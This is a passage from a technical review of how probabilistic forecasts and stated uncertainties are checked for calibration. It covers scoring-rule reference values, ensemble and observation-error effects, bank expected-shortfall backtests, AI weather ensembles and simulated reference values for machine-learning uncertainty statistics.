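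They propose a second test, which computes the share of simulated scores at or below the actual score. This share should be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. They mainly want to check forecasts of several quantities at once, for which the ordinary PIT is not uniform. For a single quantity with a normal forecast, the logarithmic score increases with distance from the mean, so the second test is the same as testing the folded PIT values.

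We calculated the reference values of the four forecasters and the scores that they would get in the long run:

| Forecaster | Logarithmic score: reference | Logarithmic score: long run | CRPS: reference | CRPS: long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.419 | 1.419 | 0.564 | 0.564 |
| Hamill's | 1.506 | 1.522 | 0.621 | 0.614 |
| Unfocused | 1.530 | 1.530 | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| Climatological | 1.766 | 1.766 | 0.798 | 0.798 |

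The unfocused forecaster matches both reference values exactly, even though its forecast is wrong every time. The forecast has two humps that mirror each other, and the outcome always comes from just one of them. Because of the symmetry, outcomes from either hump get the same average score, so the average is the same as it would be if outcomes came from both. An entropy test with either score would therefore fail to detect the error, however much data it used.

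A check by Tsyplakov can detect that the unfocused forecaster is not auto-calibrated. If a forecast is auto-calibrated, its PIT values (converted to a normal scale) should be uncorrelated with its mean. The unfocused forecaster's PIT values are too low when the spurious hump in its forecast pushes the mean up, and too high when the hump pushes the mean down. In simulated series of 150 observations, the check rejected an unfocused forecaster 99.8% of the time and an ideal one 4.5%, close to the intended 5%.

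Hamill's forecaster appears overconfident under the logarithmic score and underconfident under the CRPS. The logarithmic version of the entropy test would tend to reject this forecaster after about 9,600 cases, compared with about 180,000 for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the PIT values.

### Tests for probabilities and for normal forecasts

The idea of comparing a score with its own expected value is older than the entropy test. Spiegelhalter applied it in 1986 to forecasts that give a probability p for a yes-or-no event, using the Brier score (y − p)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If p is right, the expected score is p(1 − p). Since y² = y, the difference between the score and this value simplifies to

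(y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (y − p)(1 − 2p)

which has variance (1 − 2p)² p(1 − p). Adding up over all cases gives the test statistic

z = Σ (y − p)(1 − 2p) / √[Σ (1 − 2p)² p(1 − p)]

This statistic is approximately standard normal if the forecaster is calibrated. *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (2026) describes the test based on it as one of the most widely used formal calibration tests in machine learning and clinical prediction.

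The test needs no assumption about the shape of the errors, because p fixes the whole distribution of a yes-or-no outcome, and so also the variance of the score. But it assumes that the outcomes are independent, as *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates* points out for forecasts of loan defaults. That assumption fails if a recession makes many borrowers default together. The test also gives no weight to forecasts of exactly 50%, since their Brier score is 0.25 whatever happens. Because the test sums over all cases, mistakes in opposite directions can cancel.

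*Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* (Pawel and Held, 2020) used the test on forecasts of whether repeating a published experiment would again give a statistically significant result. For 21 social-science experiments, a prediction market had a Brier score of 0.114, far better than the 0.272 to 0.346 of four statistical methods. Yet the market's z was −2.0, weak evidence of miscalibration (p = 0.044). Its z was negative because the market scored better than its own probabilities implied, so it was too cautious.

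*A Score Regression Approach to Assess Calibration of Continuous Probabilistic Predictions* (Held, Rufibach and Balabdaoui, 2010) develops tests for normal forecasts of continuous outcomes. As Pawel and Held explain, normality makes it possible to derive the expected value and variance of the average score under perfect calibration. The auditor can then test whether the actual average is too far from the expected one. Other tests regress the individual scores on a function of the forecast variance to check whether the scores rise with the stated uncertainty as they should (for the CRPS, in proportion to u). *Calibration tests for count data based on proper scoring rules* (Meyer, 2015) provides software for similar tests of count forecasts, assuming a Poisson or negative binomial distribution.

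Pawel and Held applied four of these tests to normal forecasts of the effect size in each repeated experiment. For 31 philosophy experiments, one set of forecasts came from a naive method, which assumed that the original experiment and its repetition measured exactly the same effect. Another set came from a method that allowed the effect to vary between the two. Both methods had an average CRPS of 0.12 and PIT histograms that looked acceptable. But the four tests together gave strong evidence against the naive method (combined p-value 0.0005) and none against the second (0.81). Coverage of the 95% intervals agreed with the tests, at about 84% for the naive method and 94% for the second.

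The scores of individual cases are not normally distributed, even when the forecasts are. *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* (2026) scored a standard normal forecast on 100,000 standard normal outcomes and found a skewness of 1.9 for the CRPS (a symmetric distribution has a skewness of 0). Tests that assume the average score is normally distributed are therefore only approximate for small datasets.

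### The exact reference value of the normal NLL

Many chemists report the NLL for models that state only a standard deviation u, using the normal density. For a prediction with error E, the score is

−ln[(1/(u√(2π))) e^(−E²/2u²)] = ½ (E²/u² + ln u² + ln 2π)

The first term in the brackets on the right is the squared z-score. Averaging over all predictions gives

NLL = ½ (ZMS + mean of ln u² + ln 2π)

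The ZMS has an expected value of 1 for a calibrated model, so the reference value is

NLL_ref = ½ (1 + mean of ln u² + ln 2π)

Pernot points out that this formula makes simulation unnecessary. Subtracting the reference value from the NLL leaves ½(ZMS − 1), so comparing the two amounts to checking whether the ZMS is 1.

Suppose one model predicts an uncertainty of 1 kilocalorie per mole for half of its molecules and 2 for the other half. Its reference value is 1.77. If its NLL is 1.90, its ZMS is 1.27, so the ratio of squared error to squared uncertainty is on average 27% too high. A second model predicts an uncertainty of 2 for every molecule, and its NLL and reference value are both 2.11. The first model has the better (lower) score, even though only the second matches its reference value.

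Pernot recommends using the NLL only when D is normal. Its reference value does not depend on normality, however, because the expected ZMS is the same under any D. Apart from constants, the normal NLL is the same as the Dawid–Sebastiani score, which uses only the mean and variance of a forecast. An auditor can use the NLL as a Dawid–Sebastiani score for a model that provides only u, without claiming that the errors are normal.

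The shape of D still determines how far the NLL strays from its reference value by chance. For N independent predictions with fixed uncertainties, only the ZMS varies, so

variance of NLL = (κ − 1) / 4N

where κ is the kurtosis of D, the expected fourth power of a z-score. It is 3 for a normal distribution and 6 for t_s(6). With 5,000 predictions, the standard deviation of the NLL is 0.010 in the normal case and 0.016 under t_s(6).

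An auditor who relies on the normal value will therefore reject too many calibrated models. We calculate that a test with an intended false-alarm rate of 5% would reject a model with correct uncertainties and t_s(6) errors about one time in five. A larger test set would not help, because both standard deviations shrink at the same rate. Estimating the spread from the observed scores, as the entropy test does, solves this problem. But for Student distributions with 4 or fewer degrees of freedom, κ is infinite, and this estimate becomes unreliable too.

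### A wrong forecast that beats its reference value

The expected CRPS itself depends on the shape of D. In an example we calculated ourselves, a model issues a normal forecast with the correct mean and the correct standard deviation of 1, but its errors follow t_s(6).

A draw Z from t_s(6) is equivalent to a normal draw whose variance V is itself random, with an average of 1. If X is a draw from the forecast, then X − Z is normal with variance 1 + V for any given V, and its average absolute size is √(2/π) × √(1 + V). The expected CRPS is therefore

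√(2/π) × E√(1 + V) − 1/√π

For normal errors, V is always 1, and the result is 1.128 − 0.564 = 0.564. For t_s(6), the average of √(1 + V) is 1.390 instead of 1.414, and the result is 1.109 − 0.564 = 0.545. The square root is concave, so variation in V always lowers the average of √(1 + V). The same happens with any D that mixes normal distributions of different variances.

The model thus scores better than its reference value of 0.564, even though its forecast has the wrong shape. The table shows why this is consistent with propriety, which means that no forecast can beat the true distribution on average.

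| Forecast | Errors | Expected CRPS | CRPS reference | Expected logarithmic score | Logarithmic reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | normal | 0.564 | 0.564 | 1.419 | 1.419 |
| t_s(6) | normal | 0.566 | 0.544 | 1.436 | 1.389 |
| Normal | t_s(6) | 0.545 | 0.564 | 1.419 | 1.419 |
| t_s(6) | t_s(6) | 0.544 | 0.544 | 1.389 | 1.389 |

Propriety concerns comparisons between different forecasts of the same outcomes. When the errors follow t_s(6), the correct forecast scores 0.544 and the normal one 0.545, so the correct forecast has the lower, better score, as propriety requires. Checking a score against a reference value instead keeps the forecast fixed and compares two sets of outcomes, the real ones and those drawn from the forecast distribution. Propriety does not determine which set gives the lower score. Errors from t_s(6) tend to give lower scores than normal errors with the same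 variance because most of them are smaller.

In this example, an auditor who has only u and assumes a normal distribution would find the CRPS 3.4% below its reference value, as it would be if the errors were normal and the uncertainties were 3.5% too large. A test based on the normal spread would tend to reject the model after about 1,700 predictions. The low CRPS and the hump in the PIT histogram would both suggest shrinking the uncertainties.

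The opposite mismatch, a Student forecast of normal outcomes, can make the forecaster look overconfident, depending on the score. Knüppel and colleagues note that this happens under the logarithmic score but not under the Dawid–Sebastiani score, as long as the forecast has the correct mean and variance.

### How scores penalize errors of scale and tail

When every available forecast is wrong, different proper scores can rank different forecasts best. Waghmare and Ziegel note that this can persist even with unlimited data. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) compares two forecasts, one that multiplies the true scale by some factor and one that divides it by the same factor. It proves that the CRPS always favors the narrower forecast, while for normal distributions the logarithmic score favors the wider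 one.

For a standard normal outcome, we calculate the following penalties above the score of the correct forecast:

| Forecast variance | Extra logarithmic score | Extra CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Half the true variance | 0.153 | 0.014 |
| Twice the true variance | 0.097 | 0.020 |

Buchweitz and colleagues found the same tendency in forecasts of Covid-19 deaths in the United States. Teams that issued relatively wide forecasts generally ranked at least as high under the logarithmic score as under the CRPS, and the reverse held for teams with narrow forecasts. One team ranked sixth under the logarithmic score but second under the CRPS. A developer who selects models by CRPS may therefore systematically underestimate uncertainty.

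Neither score penalizes a wrong tail heavily. When the errors follow t_s(6), issuing a normal forecast with the correct variance adds only 0.0015 to the CRPS and 0.030 to the logarithmic score. For normal errors, we calculate that understating the standard deviation by 10% raises the CRPS by about as much, and understating it by 15% raises the logarithmic score by about as much.

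## What do forecast verifiers have to assume?

When a forecast is a full distribution, its PIT values should be uniform and its expected score should equal its entropy. These reference values are for ideal conditions. In practice, weather forecasters have a few dozen simulations instead of a full distribution, their measurements are imperfect, and their cases come from neighboring days and places, so they aren't independent. Each of these limitations changes the results a perfect forecast would get, and verifiers have to make assumptions to correct for them.

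### Ensembles of limited size

Weather centers usually run a model many times, with slightly different starting conditions or random changes during each run. These runs are the members of an ensemble. An auditor can check the ensemble by ranking each observation among the members' forecasts and plotting how often each rank occurs. This plot is called the rank histogram, and *Verification* (Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen, 2017) describes it as the discrete equivalent of the PIT histogram.

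If the observation and the n members are independent draws from the same distribution, all orders are equally likely, so the observation has probability 1/(n + 1) of taking each of the n + 1 ranks, whatever the shape of the distribution. It falls outside the range of the members with probability 2/(n + 1), which is 3.8% for 51 members.

Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen also describe the reliability index, which adds up the absolute differences between the actual and expected share of cases in each bin. Like the ENCE, it is above zero even for a perfect forecast, for which we calculate an expected value of about 0.11 with 10 members and 500 independent cases.

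Another common check compares the spread of the members with the error of their mean. For a perfect ensemble, Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, give the relation

E[(ensemble mean − truth)²] = (n + 1)/n × E[s²]

where s² is the variance of the members. The truth varies around the center of the forecast distribution with variance σ², and the mean of n members misses that center by a random amount with variance σ²/n. With 10 members, the mean squared error should therefore be 10% larger than the mean variance. Forecasters often report a spread–skill ratio, the square root of the mean variance divided by the mean squared error. After correction for ensemble size, its reference value is 1. According to *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026), this holds if the observation is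 "second-order exchangeable" with the members, meaning that its mean, variance and correlations match theirs. The distribution can have any shape.

The shape of the distribution starts to matter when the auditor divides each error by the spread of its ensemble. If 10 members and the truth are all draws from the same normal distribution, the z-scores follow a Student's t distribution with 9 degrees of freedom, stretched by √1.1, because a standard deviation estimated from 10 draws is noisy. We calculate a ZMS of 1.41 instead of 1, and intervals of ±1.96 standard deviations contain only about 91% of the outcomes. Even with 50 members, the ZMS is 1.06. These values would change if the members were not normal, so an auditor needs to know the shape to set the reference value for a model that takes u from a small ensemble.

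The same noise flattens plots of squared error against ensemble variance. *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates* (2026) shows this with forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), treating one member as the observation so that the rest form a perfect ensemble. It warns against taking a shallow slope as proof of a faulty model. In an example of our own, a perfect 50-member ensemble has a true variance of 1 in half of the cases and 2 in the other half. The slope is about 0.7 if the members are normal and about 0.5 if they follow t_s(6). With an unlimited ensemble, it would be 1 for either distribution.

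Ensemble size also affects scores. If the members and the outcome are independent draws from the same distribution, the CRPS of the ensemble has the expected value

½ E|X − X′| × (1 + 1/n)

If the outcome and the ensemble members are all drawn from a standard normal distribution, the expected CRPS is 0.621 with 10 members, 0.575 with 50 and 0.564 with an unlimited number. The "fair" CRPS removes this dependence on ensemble size by dividing the sum of the distances between members by n(n − 1) instead of n². But as Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) point out in *AIFS-CRPS*, if all members but one exactly equal the outcome, the last one can take any value without affecting the fair score. They therefore trained ECMWF's AI ensemble with a blend of 95% fair and 5% ordinary CRPS.

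### Errors in the observations

Hamill (2001) warned in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* that a rank histogram can mislead if verifiers ignore errors in the observations. Measurement errors add to the differences between forecasts and observations, but a forecast of the true weather does not allow for them. Bessac and Naveau (2021), in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*, give an example where the truth and a perfect forecast both follow N(0, 2), while the measurements follow N(0, 3). We calculate that the forecast's 90% intervals contain only 82% of the measurements, so the perfect forecast looks too narrow.

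In *Effects of observation errors on the statistics for ensemble spread and reliability*, Saetra, Bidlot and colleagues (2002) used the Lorenz equations, a simple chaotic system, to generate 60,000 forecasts with 51 members each. When the starting spread was correct and the observations were exact, the rank histogram was almost flat. Adding normal noise to the observations, with a standard deviation of 2% of the average value, made the histogram strongly U-shaped. An ensemble with only a quarter of the correct starting spread, checked against exact observations, produced nearly the same shape. An auditor could not tell from the histogram alone whether the ensemble or the observations had caused it.

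They corrected this by adding noise with the same distribution to every member before ranking the observation, which made the perfect ensemble's histogram flat again. They applied the method to ECMWF's forecasts of ocean wave height three days ahead. More than 25% of buoy and platform measurements fell outside the ensemble, compared with the expected 3.8%. After they added normal noise with a standard deviation of 12% of the wave height, the share dropped below 10%. They concluded that the spread was still too small, but by much less than it had seemed. The apparent shortfall depends on the assumed 12%, since a larger measurement error would explain more of the outliers.

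Forecasters often check their forecasts against an analysis, a gridded estimate of the weather that combines observations with a short forecast. Saetra and colleagues did this for the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals. In short-range forecasts, outliers peaked at 7% in Europe, where observations are dense, and at 10–12% in other regions. Adding noise based on estimated analysis errors nearly eliminated the peak. However, an analysis is not independent of the forecast. ECMWF arranged its starting conditions symmetrically around the analysis, so there were no outliers at the start, and this effect seemed to last for about a day.

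An auditor can correct the comparison of spread and error by subtracting the variance of the observation errors from the mean squared error, but correcting a rank histogram requires the whole distribution of those errors. In an example we calculated, a perfect forecast has variance 1, and the thermometer is exact 95% of the time but otherwise has normal errors with variance 10, so the average error variance is 0.5. An auditor who knows this average but assumes normal errors would widen the forecast to a normal distribution with variance 1.5. The spread and error would then match perfectly, but the 50% intervals would contain 57% of the measurements and the 99% intervals only 98%. This resembles the pattern for t_s(6) errors, although here the heavy tails come from the thermometer.

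Observation errors can also change which forecast gets the best score. Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, explains that when observations contain errors, proper scoring rules favor good forecasts of the observations rather than of the truth. Suppose the truth follows N(0, 1) and the measurement errors have variance 0.5. The correct forecast, N(0, 1), has an expected logarithmic score of 1.669, but the wrong forecast, N(0, 1.5), has a lower and therefore better score of 1.622.

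Ferro proposes corrected scores whose average equals the score the forecast would have received against the truth. For the normal logarithmic score, subtracting 0.5 from each squared error achieves this. The expected scores become 1.419 for the correct forecast and 1.455 for the wrong one, which restores the right order. More generally, Bessac and Naveau note that the correction requires the distribution of the measurement for each possible true value. They propose averaging the score over the true values that are plausible given the measurement. This makes the score less variable but also requires the distribution of the truth.

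### Dependence between cases

Correct forecasts have independent PIT values if each forecast uses all earlier outcomes. A ten-day forecast issued on Tuesday cannot do this, because the outcome of Monday's ten-day forecast is still nine days away. Both forecasts can therefore miss the same storm, even if their distributions are correct. Neighboring places also share much of their weather, so their PIT values can be dependent too. Dependence leaves each PIT value uniform, but it makes the histogram more uneven than a standard test allows for.

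Suppose an auditor collects 365 days of correct forecasts from four weather stations so close together that their PIT values are identical each day. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test treats the 1,460 values as independent and sets its 5% threshold at 0.036, when the right threshold for 365 independent cases is 0.071. We calculate that the test would reject the correct forecasts about 75% of the time. With two such stations, it would reject them 32% of the time.

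Hamill proposes using only cases far enough apart in time and space to be considered independent. This discards data, and the verifier must judge how far apart is enough. *Rank Histograms and Correlations* (2010) shows that correlation between members also changes the histogram, and describes how to filter out both kinds of correlation.

Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, kept all their cases but adjusted for dependence. They first averaged each forecast's scores over the globe, which left one value for each of 337 starting dates. Then they resampled blocks of consecutive dates, with a block length of

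max(N^(1/3), 3(1 + r)/(1 − r))

where N is the number of starting dates and r is the correlation between successive values. If r is 0.5, the blocks contain 9 dates. If r is 0.8, they contain 27, and the year provides only about 12 separate blocks. The method assumes that dependence mostly dies out within a block. It also can't show how the results would vary from year to year, because all the dates come from 2018.

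### Bank risk models

Banks must test their forecasts of rare losses. The traditional measure, value at risk (VaR), is a loss that should be exceeded on a fixed share of days, such as 1%. Regulators test it by counting the days when losses exceeded the VaR. If the forecasts are right and the exceedances are independent, the count over 250 trading days at the 1% level follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 2.5, and the chance of six or more exceedances is 4.1%. This holds for any continuous loss distribution, because the test uses only the number of exceedances, not their size.

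In 2013, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall (ES), the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. Testing it requires looking at the size of the losses. Acerbi and Szekely (2014), in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall*, propose three tests. Their second uses the statistic

Z₂ = 1 − [Σ (loss / ES)] / (0.025 T)

where T is the number of days and the sum covers the days with losses beyond the 2.5% quantile. Its reference value is 0, and negative values suggest that the bank underestimated its risk. Over 250 days, the forecasts imply 6.25 such days. If there are nine and the losses average 1.2 times the ES, Z₂ is 1 − 10.8/6.25, or −0.73.

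Whether −0.73 is low enough to reject the forecasts depends on how Z₂ varies by chance. Acerbi and Szekely simulate this by drawing artificial profits and losses from the bank's own predictive distributions. But if the regulator has kept only the excess losses and the ES forecasts, the regulator has to assume a distribution, as does an auditor who has only u. They therefore calculated the critical values for several distributions centered on zero:

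| Assumed distribution | 5% level | 0.01% level |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | −0.70 | −1.8 |
| Student, ν = 10 | −0.71 | −1.9 |
| Student, ν = 5 | −0.74 | −2.0 |
| Student, ν = 3 | −0.82 | −4.4 |

A Z₂ of −0.73 would lead to rejection at the 5% level under the first two distributions but not the other two. Still, the 5% values are close together, because most of the variation in Z₂ comes from the number of bad days, which doesn't depend on the tail. We calculate that the standard deviation of Z₂ is 0.40 under a normal distribution and 0.47 under a Student distribution with ν = 3. The 0.01% level is more sensitive to the tail, because a single very large loss can determine the result when tails are heavy.

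Acerbi and Szekely recommend fixed thresholds of −0.7 and −1.8 for all banks. They accept that these would be too strict for ν = 3, but argue that such heavy tails are a problem in themselves. Spring (2021), in *Backtesting the Expected Shortfall*, repeated the exercise with models fitted to daily returns of the S&P 500 stock index, for a test period from October 2018 to October 2019. The fitted Student distributions had an average ν of only 2.54, so such heavy tails can arise in practice. Ignoring the sign, the critical value at the 5% level was 0.88, compared with 0.71 for fitted normal distributions. At the 0.01% level it was 5.60, compared with 1.70. The figure of 5.60 is uncertain because Spring ran 10,000 simulations for each model, so only one or two extreme draws determine the 0.01% level.

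Z₂ can have a stable critical value and still be poor at detecting a wrong tail. In one of Acerbi and Szekely's experiments, the bank assumed nearly normal returns, but the actual returns had the same variance and a Student tail with ν = 3. At a significance level of 4.4%, Z₂ detected the problem only 12% of the time, about as often as counting VaR exceedances did. Their third test, which uses PIT values and the full predictive distributions, detected it 49% of the time.

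### AI weather ensembles in 2025 and 2026

Developers of AI weather models mostly check calibration with rank histograms and spread–skill ratios. They often compare forecasts with ERA5, ECMWF's gridded reconstruction of past weather, which many of these models are also trained on. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) and Almeida and colleagues check global ensembles this way. *HRRRCast* (2025) describes a regional model, and *Controllable Probabilistic Forecasting with Stochastic Decomposition Layers* (2025) adds randomness at several stages of a forecasting network.

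| Ensemble | Statistic | Result | Observation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HRRRCast* | spread–error ratio | 0.6 on average | no term for it in the ratio |
| *FourCastNet 3* | rank histogram with 50 members | too wide at 6 hours, too narrow from 24 hours, then gradually flatter | ERA5 treated as the truth |
| *Controllable Probabilistic Forecasting with Stochastic Decomposition Layers* | spread–skill ratio and rank histogram | ratio below 1 at first, about 1 by days 5–10; U-shaped histogram at 6 hours | no term for it in the ratio |
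| Almeida and colleagues, global grid | spread–skill ratio | 1.03 on day 1, 0.93 on day 10 | ERA5 treated as the truth |
| Almeida and colleagues, weather stations | spread–skill ratio | 0.84–0.93 for temperature, 0.80–0.97 for wind speed | station readings treated as the truth |

Ignoring observation error matters most at short range, where forecast errors are small, and several of these ensembles look narrowest there. Errors in the data used for checking could account for some of that shortfall. For the station temperatures in the last row, we calculate that observation errors would explain the whole shortfall if they made up 14% to 29% of the mean squared difference between forecasts and readings. Almeida and colleagues instead suspect the last stage of their model, which converts the gridded forecast into station forecasts without adding randomness. We can't distinguish the two explanations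 from the ratio alone.

Their better results against ERA5 are also questionable. They trained the ensemble by minimizing the fair CRPS against ERA5, and Ferro's argument about proper scores applies to training as well as evaluation. The ensemble may have learned a spread that covers the errors in ERA5 as well as the uncertainty of the weather. A ratio near 1 would then mean that the ensemble is calibrated for ERA5, but not necessarily for the weather.

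Even with perfect observations, an ensemble with a spread-to-error ratio of 1 can have large faults. Dirkson and Buehner simulated an ensemble whose members have a variance of 4 around the long-run average, while the truth has a variance of 1. The members are also too similar to each other, by just enough to make the spread match the error, and the rank histogram is flat. From their parameters, we calculate that when the ensemble mean is 3 units above normal, the truth is on average only 1.6 units above normal. That gap of 1.4 units is large compared with the members' standard deviation of 0.84, so the ensemble greatly exaggerates unusual weather even though it appears calibrated overall. *Xaurora* (2026) partly checks for this by comparing spread and error separately for grid points with low and high spread. Dirkson and Buehner recommend checking the members' long-run mean and variance,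 as well as their correlation with the truth. For AI ensembles in general, *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?* (2026) describes the question in its title as still open.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) corrects for observation error, although it compares forecasts rather than certifying their calibration. It found that the ranking of AI ensembles and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble depended partly on which dataset was used as the truth. It then applied Ferro's correction to the Brier score, treating cases where ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis differed on whether an extreme occurred as random misclassification. With this correction, the AI models did better on extremes than the physics-based ensemble, whichever dataset was used as the truth. The correction can't account for errors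 common to both datasets, which share many observations.

In the same work, 50–52% of record temperatures at weather stations were above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based one. These figures should not be compared with the few percent one would expect from a rank histogram, because selecting cases for their extreme outcomes makes even a perfect ensemble look too low.

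## How is a reference value simulated?

An ensemble forecast provides its own distribution, so verifiers can derive the results a perfect ensemble would get. Many machine-learning models provide only an uncertainty u for each prediction. Several statistics that compare u with the errors then have no fixed target, because the value expected of a calibrated model depends on the uncertainties in the test set and on the error distribution D.

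A common example is the rank correlation between absolute errors and stated uncertainties. An auditor ranks the N predictions by u, ranks them again by absolute error, and takes the difference d between the two ranks of each prediction. Spearman's rank correlation is then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [N(N² − 1)]

The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Developers still often treat 1 as the target. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (2025), on models of the forces between atoms, describes 1 as perfect agreement and higher values as better. *On Uncertainty Prediction for Deep-Learning-based Particle Image Velocimetry* (2025), on networks that measure fluid flow from images, treats values approaching 1 as confirmation that the uncertainties are reliable.

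### Why perfect uncertainties give a low correlation

The stated uncertainty describes the typical size of an error, and any single error can be much smaller or larger. Suppose two predictions have uncertainties u₁ and u₂, where u₁ is the smaller, and their errors are normal. The ratio of two independent standard normal draws follows a Cauchy distribution, so the prediction with the smaller uncertainty has the larger error with probability

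(2/π) arctan(u₁/u₂)

Suppose two predictions have independent errors, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation equal to the stated uncertainty, u₁ or u₂. The prediction with the smaller uncertainty, u₁, still has the larger absolute error with probability 47% if u₂ is 10% larger than u₁, 30% if it is twice as large, and 20% if it is three times as large. Ranking predictions by uncertainty therefore puts many pairs in the wrong order of absolute error, even when the uncertainties are perfect.

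Rasmussen and colleagues (2023) drew normal errors with known standard deviations and used those standard deviations as the stated uncertainties. The rank correlation between uncertainty and absolute error was about 0.55 over a wide range of uncertainties, and 0.31 for uncertainties between 0.5 and 1.5, a more realistic range for chemical data. When they averaged 100 absolute errors at each uncertainty, the correlation rose to 0.99, so the low values came from the randomness of single errors.

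We calculate from the formula for pairs that evenly spread uncertainties give a correlation of 0.21 if the highest is twice the lowest, 0.31 if it is three times the lowest and 0.50 if it is ten times the lowest. A correlation of 1 would require u to predict the size of every error. Pernot explains that large errors should come with large uncertainties, but small errors can come with any uncertainty.

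Without a target, researchers have interpreted similar correlations differently. Rasmussen and colleagues cite one group that found correlations between 0.2 and 0.65 and called its uncertainties a useful proxy for error. Another found 0.52 and warned against relying on the ranking.

### Confidence curves

Pernot first simulated a reference for a different ranking method, the confidence curve. The curve plots the root mean squared error of the predictions that remain after an auditor removes the 1% with the largest u, then the 2%, the 3% and so on. If the uncertainties are informative, the curve falls.

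Auditors usually compared this curve with an "oracle", which discards the predictions with the largest actual errors first. The oracle depends only on the errors, not the uncertainties, and would be a realistic target only if every error were exactly as large as its stated uncertainty. Pernot (2022), in *Confidence curves for UQ validation*, proposed replacing the oracle with a curve for errors drawn at random from distributions with standard deviation u.

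Suppose half of the predictions have u = 1 and half have u = 2, and the errors are normal with these standard deviations. The root mean squared error of the whole set is 1.58. Removing the half with u = 2 lowers it to 1.00. We calculate that the oracle would lower it to 0.51, so perfect uncertainties would appear much worse than the oracle.

To construct the new reference, Pernot draws artificial errors for the actual uncertainties, computes a confidence curve from them, and repeats this about 500 times. The average of these curves is the reference curve, and a band around it contains 95% of them. If the curves use the root mean squared error, their average hardly depends on D, because the expected squared error of the remaining predictions is their mean u². The width of the band does depend on D. If the curves use the mean absolute error, both the average and the width depend on D, which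 makes them less suitable.

*Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists* (Pernot, 2022) compares two published models of uncertainty for reaction rates. Both ranked the predictions in the same order, so they had identical confidence curves and would have had identical rank correlations. But some of the first model's prediction intervals were too wide by a factor of up to eight, compared with at most about two for the second model. Plots of the errors against the uncertainties showed that the second model was much better, and the simulated references, which used the actual size of the uncertainties, confirmed this.

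The simulated reference isn't needed for every purpose. For active learning, where a developer uses the uncertainties to select new training cases, Pernot considers a steadily falling confidence curve sufficient, even if the uncertainties aren't calibrated.

### The simulation step by step

The same procedure works for any statistic that an auditor can compute from errors and uncertainties:

1. Keep the stated uncertainties u₁, …, u_N of the actual predictions.
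2. Choose a distribution D with mean 0 and variance 1, such as a standard normal distribution.
3. For each prediction, draw a value εᵢ from D and multiply it by uᵢ to get an artificial error.
4. Compute the statistic from the artificial errors and the actual uncertainties.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, typically 1,000, and average the results.

The average is the simulated reference value. Its calculation doesn't use the actual errors, so it describes what the statistic would be if the stated uncertainties were right and D were the true error distribution. The draws are independent, which real errors may not be.

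In step 4, the auditor must use the same statistic as for the actual errors. For the ENCE, this means using the same formula and the same bins, so that the reference value includes what chance adds to the score with that number of bins. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) uses 15 bins and compares mean squared errors with mean squared uncertainties, omitting the square roots in the definition by Levi and colleagues. When the gaps are small, omitting the roots roughly doubles both the score and the reference value.

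The reference value also changes with the test set, even for the same model. Rasmussen and colleagues trained a network on noisy values of y = x³ for inputs between −4 and 4. On 1,000 test inputs from the same range, the simulated rank correlation was 0.27 and the observed one was 0.05. When they widened the test range to between −6 and 6, both correlations were 0.65. The wider range included inputs unlike any in the training data, where the errors and stated uncertainties were much larger, which made the predictions easier to rank.

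### Nine random forests

Rasmussen and colleagues introduced simulated reference values for the rank correlation and the NLL. They note that these resemble Pernot's reference for confidence curves, which appeared while they were preparing their own work. Their main test used the nine random forests described earlier, which predict a solubility measure called logP and had training sets of 100 to 150,000 molecules. For each forest, they simulated 1,000 sets of normally distributed errors for the 5,000 test molecules. The table shows four of the nine forests.

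| Training molecules | Rank correlation: observed | Rank correlation: simulated | NLL: observed | NLL: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 1.73 | 1.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 1.32 | 1.24 |
| 150,000 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 1.11 | 1.09 |

In the simulations, even perfect uncertainties with this spread gave a correlation of only about 0.2. The observed correlations were clearly lower for all nine forests. This is because, for most of the forests, the low uncertainties were too low and the high ones too high, as plots of error size against stated uncertainty show. The simulated errors therefore differed more between low and high uncertainties than the actual errors did.

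The NLL results were different. With 100 training molecules, the NLL was far above its reference value, which suggests the uncertainties were too small overall. With 1,000 or 150,000, it was only about two standard deviations above, because the faults at the two ends of the range mostly canceled out.

Unlike the rank correlation, the normal NLL doesn't need a simulation, because it has the exact reference value derived earlier. The difference between the observed and reference values is half of ZMS − 1, so the figures in the table imply a ZMS of about 1.54 for the forest with 100 training molecules and 1.04 for the one with 150,000. The standard deviation of 0.010 calculated earlier for 5,000 normal errors matches the 0.01 that Rasmussen and colleagues obtained by simulation.

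An observed correlation above the reference value also suggests a problem. Rasmussen and colleagues also tested a neural network trained on 150,000 molecules, deriving its uncertainties from the distance between a new molecule and similar training molecules. The observed correlation was 0.23 and the simulated one 0.13, because the stated uncertainties were too close together. The researchers then converted distances into uncertainties with a more flexible formula, which spread the uncertainties out without changing their order. The observed correlation stayed at 0.23, but the simulated one rose to 0.24.

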